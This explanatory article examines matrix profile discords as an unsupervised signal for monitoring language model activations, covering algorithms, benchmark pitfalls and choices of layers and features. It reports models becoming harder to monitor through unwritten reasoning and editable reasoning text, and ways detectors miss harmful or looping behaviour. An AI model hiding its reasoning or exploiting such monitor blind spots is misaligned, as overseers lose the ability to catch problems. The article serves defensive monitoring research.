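# Matrix profile discords as an anomaly signal in language model activations

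## What discords are meant to detect in a running model

A discord is the most unusual stretch of a long series of measurements. The matrix profile lists the distance from each stretch of a given length to its closest match elsewhere in the series, and the discord is the stretch with the largest distance. Engineers and scientists have used discords for about twenty years to find faults and oddities in recordings from motors, hearts, bus fleets and buildings. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, also produces a long series of numbers as it runs. Discords in those numbers might warn an operator of unusual activity, such as a user trying to get round the model's safety training. It is not yet known whether they would do this better than simpler scores, or how many false alarms they would raise.

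### From a conversation to an activation stream

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers (4,096 in the open model Llama-3-8B), and passes it through a stack of layers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes this vector as a shared channel, the "residual stream". Each component of the model reads from the channel, computes something and adds its result back in. Components called attention heads also read the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector for the last word of a question can carry information about the whole question. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the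 process.

An activation, or hidden state, is the vector at one layer for one token. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record the activations at a chosen layer, token by token, to get an activation stream. If a user writes 300 tokens and Llama-3-8B answers with 700, the stream is a table with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns. It resembles a recording from 4,096 sensors, but indexed by token instead of by time. The path the rows trace through the activation space is the conversation's trajectory. Some researchers instead hold the token fixed and track its vector from layer to layer. Results about these trajectories over layers do not automatically carry over to trajectories over tokens.

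### Normal behaviour repeats

A discord search slides a window, a run of consecutive points, along the series and looks for each window's nearest match among the windows that do not overlap it. *Matrix Profile XXIV* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from an industrial motor. Someone briefly applied a load to the motor during a recording of 244,189 vibration readings, which lasted about 20 seconds. People cannot see the disturbance in the data, even in a close-up of the right region. A discord search finds it without being given an example of a load, because the motor's ordinary vibration repeats in nearly the same form and the disturbed stretch has no close match.

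Discords could help monitor a deployed language model if it behaves a little like the motor. Most of its requests are familiar, and if familiar requests produce familiar sequences of activations, a window with no close match is worth inspecting. The method depends heavily on that assumption, which is less safe for a model than for a motor, which repeats itself because it rotates. Two conversations about the same spreadsheet problem may share hardly a sentence.

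There is also some reason to look at windows of tokens rather than single tokens. *Chaos in reason* (2026) tracked how two nearby trajectories drift apart as a model generates text. The gap between them was noisy when measured one token at a time, but when measured over longer windows, it rose steadily. The paper's explanation is that a single token's hidden state mostly encodes information local to that token, while the model's effective state is spread across the whole context. This is suggestive, but widening a window smooths almost any noisy curve, so the smoothness alone does not prove that windows hold more information about misbehaviour.

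### Why look for a signal that needs no labels

The usual way to build a safety monitor is to label examples of harmful and harmless use and train a classifier to tell them apart. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a classifier may do badly on cases its labelled data doesn't cover, such as new jailbreaks, harmful model behaviour that no one anticipated, and user material from fields the model has never met. The paper proposes modelling only safe data and flagging whatever looks atypical of it. This approach is "unsupervised", meaning that it needs no labelled examples of harm. Discords are also unsupervised, as are the older techniques listed in *Watch the Weights* (2025), which look for clusters or main directions of variation in activations.

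Another reason to monitor activations has become more pressing in 2026. Many current monitors read the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers, which helps only if the important reasoning is in that text. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this kind of oversight is weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute's tests found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written steps, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take about six. OpenAI's own tests also suggest that this oversight is weakening. Financial Express reports in *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* that Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning text in 60.9% of cases on medium-length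 chains of reasoning, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI is now investigating activation monitoring among other alternatives. A model has to compute activations whether or not it writes anything down, but people may not be able to read them well enough to catch a problem.

### How to measure a detector

A detector scores each case, and an operator flags the cases that score above a threshold. Suppose five ordinary conversations score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and four jailbreak attempts score 4, 6, 8 and 9. With the threshold at 5.5, the operator catches three of the four attempts, so the true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall), the share of anomalous cases flagged, is 75%. The operator also flags the ordinary conversation that scored 7, so the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of normal cases flagged, is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches all four attempts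 but raises the FPR to 40%.

AUROC summarizes the whole trade-off in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. The nine conversations make 20 such pairs, and the jailbreak attempt has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that normal cases tend to score higher than anomalous ones.

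AUROC has a drawback for anyone running a monitor because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all traffic. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the TPR at an FPR of 5%. Neither figure measures the share of alarms that are real, which depends heavily on how rare the anomalies are.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments on six models, detection was more accurate with labels. A linear probe (a simple classifier) trained on labelled activations had an AUROC between 0.972 and 0.993. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard unsupervised score, ranged from 0.756 to 0.914. It measures how far an activation lies from the mean of normal data, scaled by how much normal data vary in each direction. The two unsupervised methods that Chen and colleagues propose ranged from 0.762 to 0.937. On one of the models, Ministral 8B, the probe ranked about 7 in every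 1,000 pairs of normal and anomalous examples in the wrong order, compared with about 86 for the best unsupervised method. A classifier is therefore the better tool where good labels exist, and the reason to use discords is to look for attacks and failures that the labels miss. With a small amount of anomalous data for calibration (1% in their experiments), methods like theirs came close to the best achievable performance.

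### Three targets, and the gap between unusual and harmful

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training should prevent. Any trace of it in the activation stream would be in the tokens of the prompt or the reply. Unusual reasoning can follow an ordinary prompt and may appear only while the model is working towards its answer. Unfamiliar inputs differ from the model's normal traffic, such as text in a rare language or an uncommon file format. Most are innocent, but an operator may still want to know about them because the model could be less reliable there. These targets overlap (a jailbreak in an obscure cipher is also an unfamiliar input), but a detector that does well on one may be useless on another.

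A discord shows only that a window has no close match, which is not the same as any of the problems it is meant to detect. *Towards a Near Universal Time Series Data Mining Tool* (2018), a thesis on the matrix profile, illustrates this with a song. The chorus repeats, so it has close matches, while the intro and the guitar solo show up as discords even though nothing is wrong with them. A search for discords can also miss real problems. A model stuck in a loop is misbehaving, but each pass through the loop closely resembles the last, so a search that compares the stream with itself would give those windows some of the lowest discord scores in the conversation.

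Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, found that harmful text can score as less unusual than harmless text. The experiments, mostly on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, summarised each input by nine features of its trajectory over layers and scored it by its distance from a reference set of normal examples. When Saghir compared normal and anomalous texts of similar length, toxic inputs tended to score lower than harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.457 on toxic chatbot conversations and 0.444 on hateful tweets. The features did contain some information about toxicity, since a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the same nine reached 0.656 and 0.644. The distance score ranked the inputs wrongly because the toxic ones, though centred farther from the reference, were tightly clustered, while the normal ones were spread so widely that many lay farther out.

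The rankings for jailbreaks and spam did not reverse. They scored 0.850 and 0.848 on the data Saghir used for development, but the results were weaker on held-out examples, where the jailbreak result was no longer clearly above chance. The reversals are small, and the one for toxic conversations is uncertain on held-out data, but rankings also reversed on a separate collection of toxic comments (0.467) and on ironic tweets (0.435), which are not harmful. The irony result may also apply to discords, because Saghir also scored those tweets by their distance to the ten nearest normal examples, which is closer to what a discord search does, and that ranking was also reversed.

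An anomaly score can also do well by picking up a trivial difference between inputs. One of the other scores Saghir tested separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 0.919, in large part because the two differed in length. Among messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530.

### What evidence exists

No published study appears to have looked for matrix profile discords in language model activations. Six searches of arXiv in December 2026 found none, so there is no direct measurement of how many jailbreaks the method would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

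The closest work is *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026), which treats activations as a time series, much as a discord search would. The researchers had GPT-2-medium, an old and small model, generate 256 tokens per run, and recorded 128 numbers from four layers at each token. They combined two measures from brain research, how long correlations last and how much the synchrony between channels varies, into a single index. Across 75 runs, the index was higher when the model produced structured explanations than when it repeated a phrase, sampled very randomly or ran with damaged weights. So the order of activations over tokens seems to change with what the model is doing. But the index is one number for a whole run, so it cannot locate an unusual stretch within it. The experiment also compared conditions set up in advance,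 which is much easier than detecting an unknown anomaly in live traffic.

Two other detectors each share part of this approach. *HALT* (2026) detects hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, using a time series of candidate-token probabilities rather than activations. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) does use activations. It measures how the vector at the last token of the prompt changes from each layer to the next, and compares those changes with their usual values on clean data. Because it follows a single token across layers, it has no windows of tokens to compare.

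The remaining evidence is indirect and of three kinds. One is the mathematics of the matrix profile, which determines what a discord search will flag in a given series, as in the case of the loop, but not what real activation streams look like.

The method has a strong record on sensor data. Lu and colleagues cite a comparison of twelve anomaly detectors on 13,766 datasets in which the matrix profile and a close relative did significantly better than the rest, though they advocate discords themselves and warn that many benchmarks in the field are poor. The larger doubt is whether these results transfer to language models. Ugail and Howard note that an electrical recording of the brain takes 250 to 1,000 samples a second for minutes or hours, whereas a language model gives one sample per token and often only a few hundred in a run. That leaves far fewer earlier windows in which to find a match.

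Researchers have tested other detectors that read activations, such as those of Chen and colleagues and of Saghir, on language models and on the kinds of input a monitor would face. These detectors reduce each input to one vector or a few features. A good result from one of them shows that the activations contain a usable signal, but a nearest-neighbour search over windows of tokens might not detect it.

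## How a discord is defined and computed

The definitions are easiest to follow with one number per token, although real activations have thousands. In a series of n numbers, the window of length m at position i is the m consecutive numbers starting at i. The series has n − m + 1 windows, because the last window must end at the last number.

### Measuring how alike two windows are

Before comparing two windows, a program usually z-normalises each one by subtracting the window's mean from every value and dividing the result by the window's standard deviation. It then computes the Euclidean distance between them, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at the m positions. Normalisation removes differences in level and amplitude, so two windows with the same shape are at distance 0.

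This distance is correlation in another form. The squared values of a z-normalised window add up to m. Multiplying two such windows position by position and adding the products gives m times their correlation, r. The squared distance is therefore m + m − 2mr, or

d² = 2m(1 − r)

Perfectly correlated windows (r = 1) are at distance 0, uncorrelated windows (r = 0) are at distance √(2m), and a window and its upside-down copy (r = −1) are at distance 2√m. A window's nearest neighbour is the window that has the highest correlation with it.

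A window's distance profile lists its distance to every window in the series, including itself. Its distance to itself is always 0, and its distances to neighboring windows are usually small because they share most of their values. The search therefore skips every window that starts fewer than m positions away. The smallest remaining distance is the window's entry in the matrix profile, and the discord is the window with the largest entry. The second discord is the window with the largest entry among those that do not overlap the first.

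*HOT SAX* (Keogh, Lin and Fu, 2005) introduced discords and used a string of letters to show why overlaps matter. The string repeats "abc", except for "XXX" in the middle and "abac" later on. Each three-letter window is scored by the number of letters that differ from its closest match, and the discord is the window with the highest score. This should be "XXX", but if the search allows overlaps, "XXX" scores only 1 because it differs by one letter from "XXa", the window one position later. The discord is then "bac", which scores 2. Without overlaps, "XXX" scores 3 and is the discord. Some later software skips only windows that start within half a window length of each other, which allows partial overlaps.

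The same paper gives a reason not to search for anomalies by treating windows as points in space and finding the sparsest region. The researchers made a 50-point anomaly by shifting the second half of a slightly noisy sine wave. Counting how many windows lay close to each one did not reveal the anomaly, because a smooth window has many near-copies of itself a step or two away. Measuring the distance from each window to its nearest non-overlapping match did reveal it.

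### A series in which no single value is unusual

Consider these 14 numbers, with m = 4:

1 3 1 3 1 3 3 1 3 1 3 1 3 1

Seven of the values are 1 and seven are 3, so the mean is 2 and every value is 1 away from it. A score based on distance from the mean would be the same for all 14. The anomaly is in the order of the values, which alternate except where two 3s occur in a row.

There are 11 windows. The one at position 5 is 1 3 3 1, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so z-normalising turns it into −1, 1, 1, −1. Windows at positions 2 to 8 start too close to be compared with it, which leaves those at 1, 9, 10 and 11. The window at position 1 is 1 3 1 3, or −1, 1, −1, 1 after z-normalising. It agrees with the window at position 5 in the first two places and differs by 2 in each of the last two, so the squared distance is 4 + 4 = 8 and the distance is 2.83. The correlation is 0, so the formula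 also gives a squared distance of 2 × 4 × (1 − 0) = 8. The three other permitted windows are also 2.83 away.

The full matrix profile is in the last column below.

| Start | Window | Permitted matches start at | Best match | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 3 1 3 | 5 to 11 | 8, 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 1 3 1 | 6 to 11 | 7, 9, 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 3 1 3 | 7 to 11 | 8, 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 1 3 3 | 8 to 11 | 9, 11 | 1.84 |
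| 5 | 1 3 3 1 | 1, 9, 10, 11 | all four tie | 2.83 |
| 6 | 3 3 1 3 | 1, 2, 10, 11 | 1, 10 | 1.84 |
| 7 | 3 1 3 1 | 1, 2, 3, 11 | 2, 11 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 3 1 3 | 1 to 4 | 1, 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 1 3 1 | 1 to 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 3 1 3 | 1 to 6 | 1, 3 | 0 |
| 11 | 3 1 3 1 | 1 to 7 | 2, 7 | 0 |

The discord is the window at position 5. The windows at positions 4 and 6 also contain the double 3 and have raised scores, while every regular window has a perfect match.

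### From brute force to the exact matrix profile

The obvious way to find a discord is to compare every window with every permitted partner. That takes 28 comparisons for the series above, but the number grows with the square of the series length. Each comparison reads m values, so the total work is proportional to n²m. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Time series joins, motifs, discords and shapelets*, give the example of a refinery boiler that reports its pressure once a minute. Comparing the week-long windows in a year of readings requires about 133 billion distances, which would take 153.8 days at 0.0001 seconds each.

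HOT SAX, the algorithm in Keogh and colleagues' paper, avoids most of this work by dropping a window as soon as it can no longer be the discord. Suppose the search starts with the window at position 5 and finds its nearest neighbour at distance 2.83. Next, it happens to compare the window at position 1 first with the one at position 8, at distance 0. Since this is less than 2.83, the window at position 1 can't be the discord, and the search drops it after one comparison.

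The speedup depends on the order of the search. It should examine a strong candidate first, to set a high threshold, and then quickly find a close match for each of the others. HOT SAX estimates a good order by turning each window into a short word. It splits the window into a few equal pieces, averages each piece, and replaces the average with a letter for low, middle or high. The search starts with candidates that have rare words, and compares each candidate first with windows that share its word. A poor order slows the search but does not change the answer. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to n with a perfect order and to n² with the worst. In experiments by Keogh and colleagues, the search was three to four orders of magnitude faster than brute force. *A fast algorithm for complex discord searches in time series* (Avogadro and Dominoni, 2021) improved the order further by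 using the fact that neighboring windows tend to have neighboring matches. This version is sometimes more than 100 times faster than HOT SAX.

These searches find the discord but do not compute exact scores for most other windows, because they stop checking a window once it cannot be the discord. A monitor with a fixed alarm threshold may not need exact scores, since a window with any match closer than the threshold cannot raise an alarm.

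The matrix profile algorithms take a different route and compute every score exactly. They rely on the fact that correlation depends on only a few quantities. Multiply two windows position by position and add the products to get their dot product. Then

r = (dot product − m × mean₁ × mean₂) / (m × sd₁ × sd₂)

where the means and standard deviations (sd) are those of the two windows. Running totals supply the means and standard deviations cheaply, so the dot products are the only expensive part. MASS (Mueen's Algorithm for Similarity Search) finds the dot products of one window with all the others in a single operation. It reverses the window, pads it with zeros to match the padded series, and converts both to frequencies with the fast Fourier transform. It then multiplies them frequency by frequency and converts the result back. This gives a full distance profile in time proportional to n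 log n, however long the window is.

The STAMP algorithm computes the matrix profile by running MASS for every window and keeping the smallest permitted distance each time, which takes time proportional to n² log n. STOMP removes the log n factor by reusing earlier calculations. In the series above, the windows at positions 4 and 8 have a dot product of 18. To get the dot product of the windows at 5 and 9, STOMP subtracts the product of the two values that drop out (3 × 1) and adds the product of the two that enter (1 × 1), which gives 16. This update takes the same time for a window of 4 values as for one of 10,000, so the whole profile takes time proportional to n². Yeh and colleagues cut the boiler calculation from 153.8 days to 1.2 hours on an ordinary desktop computer. A variant of STOMP can also update the profile as each new reading arrives, in time proportional to n.

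STAMP's one advantage over STOMP is that it can process the windows in random order and so show a rough profile early. In one test on random data, the profile after a tenth of the steps looked the same as the final one. But an unfinished profile may overestimate distances, and never underestimates them, because the search may not yet have reached a window's best match. Such a window looks more isolated than it is, so a monitor that saved time with a partial or approximate search would risk extra false alarms.

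Finding discords in a single conversation takes little computation. A stream of 1,000 tokens, with one number per token, has 981 windows of 20 tokens and fewer than half a million pairs of windows to compare. Speed matters when an operator compares new windows with a large store of earlier traffic.

### Choosing the window length

The user has to choose the window length m, and the choice can determine whether the search finds anything. In the series above, m = 2 isolates the slip as the window 3 3, but the standard deviation of that window is 0, so z-normalising it would mean dividing by zero. Programs commonly ignore constant windows like this one, and every other window has a perfect match, so the search finds nothing. With m = 7, only the first and last windows are far enough apart to compare, and the other six have no permitted match. Short conversations could easily leave windows without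 a permitted match in the same way.

Matching the window to the anomaly's length does not always work either. *GraphSubDetector* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows electricity use with an abnormal two-day stretch, possibly caused by power rationing. A two-day window may miss it because the stretch closely resembles some normal days. A week-long window also includes the surrounding days, which make the change stand out. But a window that is much too long can hide a brief spike among normal data. Chen, Zhou and colleagues have an interest in showing the problem because they propose a competing detector that learns the window length, but the example does not depend on that detector.

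One remedy is to search every length in a range. According to *PANACHE* (Ranade, 2026), this is slow because existing methods compute a separate matrix profile for each length and reuse nothing between them. On five million readings and 51 lengths, the fastest exact method Ranade tested on an ordinary processor took 7.95 hours. Ranade's method took six minutes, but it looks for the closest-matching pairs of windows instead of discords. It skips many comparisons, which is harmless when looking for close pairs but can make other windows seem more isolated than they are.

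The MERLIN algorithm scans a range of lengths for discords. A newer algorithm, MADRID, computes discords at all lengths. *Ultra-Fast, Accurate, and Practical Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Time Series Data*, a dissertation on these methods, says that the order of MADRID's calculations saves time and lets users explore their data in real time. An analyst who doesn't know how long an anomaly lasts can then look at a range of candidates instead of choosing one length in advance.

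The analyst still has to choose the most anomalous of those candidates. Raw distances are misleading because they grow with the window length. At a correlation of 0.5, the distance is 4 for a window of 16 values and 8 for a window of 64. Dividing by √m corrects for this, but longer windows may still tend to score higher because more values have to match. Searching many lengths also gives ordinary data more chances to score high, so a threshold set for one length would probably produce more false alarms when applied to fifty.

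Software for sensor data often sets the subsequence length m automatically by estimating the period of the series, such as the length of a heartbeat. A stream of tokens has no obvious equivalent. Someone applying discords to a language model would probably have to choose m by experiment, or search a range of lengths and accept the extra alarms.

### What the successes on sensor data show

The early evidence for discords consists mostly of striking cases. Keogh and colleagues examined readings from a Space Shuttle valve in which an engineer had marked a fault that can't be seen in a plot of the whole series. The discord fell exactly on the marked section, and a close-up showed a double hump where the normal cycles had a single one. In a heart recording, the discord coincided with an abnormal beat that a cardiologist had marked. Lu and colleagues add a recording with an abnormal beat that a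 cardiologist said was at the limit of what he could detect by eye. They also say that more than 100 independent teams have used discords on real problems, and that they believe this is true of no other method in the field.

These cases show that discords can find subtle faults, but they give little evidence about false alarms. Lu and colleagues, for example, already knew that their heart recording contained exactly one abnormal beat, and they checked whether the top-scoring window found it. Some window scores highest in any recording, even one of a healthy heart, so the test doesn't show how often a monitor would raise a false alarm. Keogh and colleagues also left comparisons with other detectors out of their 2005 paper because, they said, they could not make the other methods work well and did not want to seem to badger fellow researchers.

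Lu and colleagues cite a broader but disputed comparison of twelve detectors in favour of discords, though they decline to use its datasets in their own tests. They say that some labels are wrong, and that one of the comparison's authors told them privately that the team had designed many of the artificial series to repeat the same anomaly so that the matrix profile would do worse than NORMA, a close relative. If so, the matrix profile did well even though many of the series were designed to disadvantage it. But the evidence for this is a private conversation and Lu and colleagues' own reading of the data, and labelling errors could have helped or hurt any of the methods.

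### How common scores flatter detectors

The problems with testing extend beyond that comparison. Lu and colleagues draw on a critique by Wu and Keogh, which found serious flaws in the field's most popular benchmarks, including wrong labels. They add that the benchmarks are often tiny, and that two of the most discussed contain series of only 1,200 and 10,321 points. Keogh helped invent discords and co-wrote both papers, so these critics have a stake in the outcome.

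The way researchers score detectors has caused more trouble. Many papers report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged points that are anomalous) with recall (the share of anomalous points that are flagged). Before computing it, researchers often credit a detector with a whole anomalous stretch if it flags any point in that stretch, because one alarm is enough to alert an operator. This adjustment can raise the score enormously.

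In a series of 1,000 points with one anomalous stretch of 100, a program that flags 50 points at random will typically hit about 5 anomalous points and 45 normal ones. Its precision is 10%, its recall is 5% and its F1 is 0.07. The adjustment credits it with all 100 anomalous points, which raises precision to 69%, recall to 100% and F1 to 0.82. Random flagging is almost certain to hit a stretch that long at least once, so it gets a good score without any ability to detect anomalies. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers not to rely on this adjusted score, since it makes random scores look competitive. In its experiments, no single measure was adequate for all kinds of anomaly.

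Unadjusted scores can also be misleading. Lu and colleagues describe a boiler that leaks throughout Christmas Day. A detector that flags the whole day and the first minute of the next would have an F1 of 0.9997, which looks like a careful measurement even though it is based on detecting a single event.

### Where discords win and lose on a cleaner benchmark

TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark, is a response to these problems. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) describes it as 1,070 series from 40 collections, with separate lists for tuning and testing detectors. Its designers removed series with labelling errors, biases or too little context to judge what was anomalous, according to *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026). The main single-channel test has 350 series. *PaAno+* (2026) gives their average length as about 51,887 points, of which 4.5% are anomalous.

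TSB-AD's main measure, VUS-PR, averages precision over different levels of recall and different amounts of tolerance at the edges of each anomaly. It does not use the adjustment. A perfect score is 1, and random scoring would get roughly the share of points that are anomalous, about 0.05 here.

*Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Yeh, 2026) reports an average of 0.410 for a version of the matrix profile and 0.423 for the best method, Sub-PCA. Sub-PCA also works on windows, but it learns the main ways they vary and flags those that don't fit. When Yeh ranked the methods on each series and averaged the ranks, the matrix profile was ahead of Sub-PCA but behind POLY. Yeh is the first author of the 2017 matrix profile paper and was testing his own system, though on a public benchmark and with open code. The result puts the matrix profile among the best methods for single-channel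 data, though even the best are far from perfect.

Yeh's system also differs from a discord search because it scores each window by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour instead of its nearest, then smooths the scores. Using more neighbours helps when an anomaly occurs more than once, because two copies of the same fault would otherwise match each other. Yeh tried 1, 5, 10 and 15 neighbours on the tuning data, and 5 gave the best average. The nine strongest other methods he lists, the weakest of which scored 0.350, do not include a plain, one-neighbour matrix profile.

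Yeh also compared the system with Sub-PCA on different kinds of series. In the table below, a positive gap means the matrix profile had the higher average VUS-PR. The groups overlap, and the last six rows split the series at the median.

| Kind of series | Number | Gap | Share of series won |
|---|---|---|---|
| One anomaly | 161 | +0.128 | 63% |
| Several anomalies | 189 | −0.134 | 42% |
| Single-point anomalies | 49 | +0.298 | 71% |
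| Longer-lasting anomalies | 322 | −0.064 | 48% |
| Short series | 175 | +0.089 | 59% |
| Long series | 175 | −0.116 | 44% |
| Few anomalous points | 175 | +0.198 | 74% |
| Many anomalous points | 175 | −0.224 | 30% |
| Brief anomalies | 175 | +0.162 | 67% |
| Long anomalies | 175 | −0.189 | 36% |

The matrix profile did best when anomalies were rare, brief and isolated, and worst when they took up much of the series. When an anomaly lasts or recurs, as when a model is stuck in a loop, its parts match each other and so don't stand out as discords. If the same were true of language models, discords would be better at detecting a short odd passage in an otherwise ordinary conversation than a jailbreak that fills most of the prompt.

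That inference calls for caution because "short" in this benchmark means up to about 18,000 points, far longer than most conversations. The system also compared each window with the entire series, including later readings, whereas a live monitor has only the past. Sub-PCA is also only one competing method, and *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues, 2026) notes that none of the surveys it reviewed found a single detector that suits every kind of data.

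## Turning activations into a series that can be searched

A basic discord search takes one number per step. Llama-3-8B produces 4,096 numbers per token at each of its 32 layers, so the user has to choose which numbers to search and how to arrange them into a series. An anomaly that does not affect the chosen series cannot show up as a discord.

### Which layer to record

*DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) gives one rule for choosing a layer. The researchers fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to classify texts, for example as hateful or not. Every prompt used the same template, which left a shared component in every token's vector. They measured this component by running the template with no text in it. Around the middle of each model, the tokens' vectors were nearly at right angles to the template's vector, so they mainly reflected the text. Towards the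 end of the model, they aligned more closely with the template's vector. The rule is to use a layer just before this alignment increases most steeply. This was layer 18 or 19 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, 22 or 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, and between 20 and 27 of 32 in Mistral-7B.

This is a reasonable starting point, although the researchers wanted to explain classifications, not find anomalies, and they read the output of one component in each layer instead of the whole residual stream. They also subtracted the template's vector from every token, which is unnecessary in a z-normalised search because z-normalisation removes constant offsets.

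The choice of layer can reverse a result. Ugail and Howard removed 12 of the 16 attention heads from each of the top four layers of GPT-2-medium, then compared the damaged model with the intact one on their index of activation dynamics. The damaged model scored higher at layers 1 and 4 (0.444 against 0.196) but lower at layers 7 and 10 (0.115 against 0.417). All four layers come before the damaged ones, so the differences probably arose because the damaged model generated different text, which then became its input. Searching several layers would protect against an unlucky choice but, like searching many window lengths, would probably add false alarms.

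Middle and late layers contain "massive activations", which *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes as values that often exceed ordinary ones by several orders of magnitude. They occur at only a few tokens and in only a few channels (a channel is one position in the vector, followed from token to token). In Llama 3 8B, the second layer adds them and the last layer cancels them. In Qwen3 8B, they run from layer 7 until the last two layers. An operator who wants to search a middle or late layer can't avoid these values and has to deal with them first.

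### Tokens or layers as the time axis

The series can also run over layers instead of tokens. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the vector of a text's last token at two points in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, giving 64 steps by 4,096 channels. The series was smooth, with correlations above 0.8 between neighbouring steps even in the earliest layers. The vector changed by larger amounts in later layers, most of all in the last third.

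In a series over layers, step 40 is the same point in the model for every prompt, so prompts of different lengths line up exactly. But such a series is poorly suited to a discord search, because windows of 8 steps give only 57 windows. Each layer also does different work, so there is no reason to expect a pattern in layers 5 to 8 to recur in layers 20 to 23, and the search would have to compare each window with the same layers in other prompts. A series over tokens is usually longer and can locate the passage in a conversation that caused the alarm, which a series over layers cannot do.

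The operator then has to choose whether to search the prompt, the reply or both. An alarm on the prompt could stop a jailbreak before the model writes anything, but unusual reasoning may appear only in the reply. If the two are joined in a conversation with one question and one answer, the switch from user to model happens only once, so a search that compares the conversation with itself may report that switch as the discord. It would be simpler to search the two parts separately and skip windows that cross the boundary.

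### Reducing thousands of numbers to a few

If an operator already knows a direction of interest, the easiest way to reduce the activations to a single series is to take the dot product of each activation with that direction. The direction might be the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The resulting series has a clear meaning, but it loses everything at right angles to the direction. Finding the direction also usually requires labelled examples, and avoiding labels was the main reason to consider discords.

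Z-normalisation can also remove the useful part of such a series. Suppose the projection stays near 0 in ordinary text and near 8 during a jailbreak, with the same small wobble in both. The two windows are identical after z-normalisation. Z-normalising makes sense for a heartbeat because it keeps the shape and removes the recording's baseline, which is irrelevant. In activations the level may be the signal, so Euclidean distance on the raw values may work better.

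Principal components need no labels. They are the directions along which normal activations vary most, and keeping the first 20 or so reduces 4,096 series to about 20. This discards the directions in which normal data vary little, where an anomaly may lie. Spikes can also distort the components. If an ordinary channel has a variance of about 1, a single value of 400 among 1,000 tokens raises its channel's variance to about 160, and the first component will point mostly along that channel. The operator should leave out tokens with such spikes before computing the components.

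Principal components also ignore the order of the tokens. Joshi and colleagues use dynamic mode decomposition, which fits a linear rule that predicts each token's vector from the one before, then breaks that rule down into patterns. In their tests, it was much better than principal components at identifying the words responsible for a classification. GPT-4.1 supplied the reference answers, and human annotators broadly agreed with it on a sample. Nobody has shown that the method has the same advantage in detecting anomalies, but the result is a reason to try reductions that take order into account.

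The norm, or length, of the vector takes even less computation, but it discards the direction. That is a serious loss because a model's components respond mostly to direction. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) points out that attention and feed-forward components in modern models rescale their inputs before using them. In a middle layer, the norm would also be largest at the tokens with massive activations, so a series of norms would mostly show where those tokens are.

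Predictive entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all possible next tokens, where p is each token's probability. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, and 1,024 equally likely tokens give 10 bits. Computing entropy doesn't require choosing a layer, and software can often do it without reading activations. However, entropy doesn't indicate what the text is about, so it may be the same for a cake recipe and for instructions for a weapon.

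### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a "feature", and people can often describe what activates it, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) used dictionaries of 16,384 features, with about 20 active on each token. The best standard SAE captured 94% of the variance in activations from Pythia-160M, a very small model, but only 73% in the larger Gemma-2-2B. The 27% lost in Gemma-2-2B may include rare patterns, since learning them would have done little to reduce the SAE's training error.

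Features are easier to interpret than raw channels, but they make poor series for a standard discord search. With 20 of 16,384 features active on each token, an average feature is active on about one token in 800. It would be zero throughout roughly 98% of 20-token windows, and a z-normalised search would have to ignore those windows. When a feature is active on only one token in a window, z-normalisation gives the same shape whether the activation was weak or strong.

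Standard SAEs also process each token separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that concepts are independent from one token to the next. It splits activations into slow-changing and fast-changing parts and finds that SAE features resemble the fast part more (0.54 against 0.35 to 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match). *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun et al., 2025) adds that SAEs do not represent relations between features, such as two features never occurring together. A strange combination of familiar features would therefore look normal in each feature's series.

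Newer SAEs try to recover the slow part. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separates high-level information, which it assumes stays steady through a passage, from information local to each token. Luo and colleagues let the SAE learn how long each feature should last. Their features carry a running value:

new value = λ × old value + (1 − λ) × current activation

With λ at 0.95, half of the old value remains after about 14 tokens. Most of the trained features were fast, and a few were very slow.

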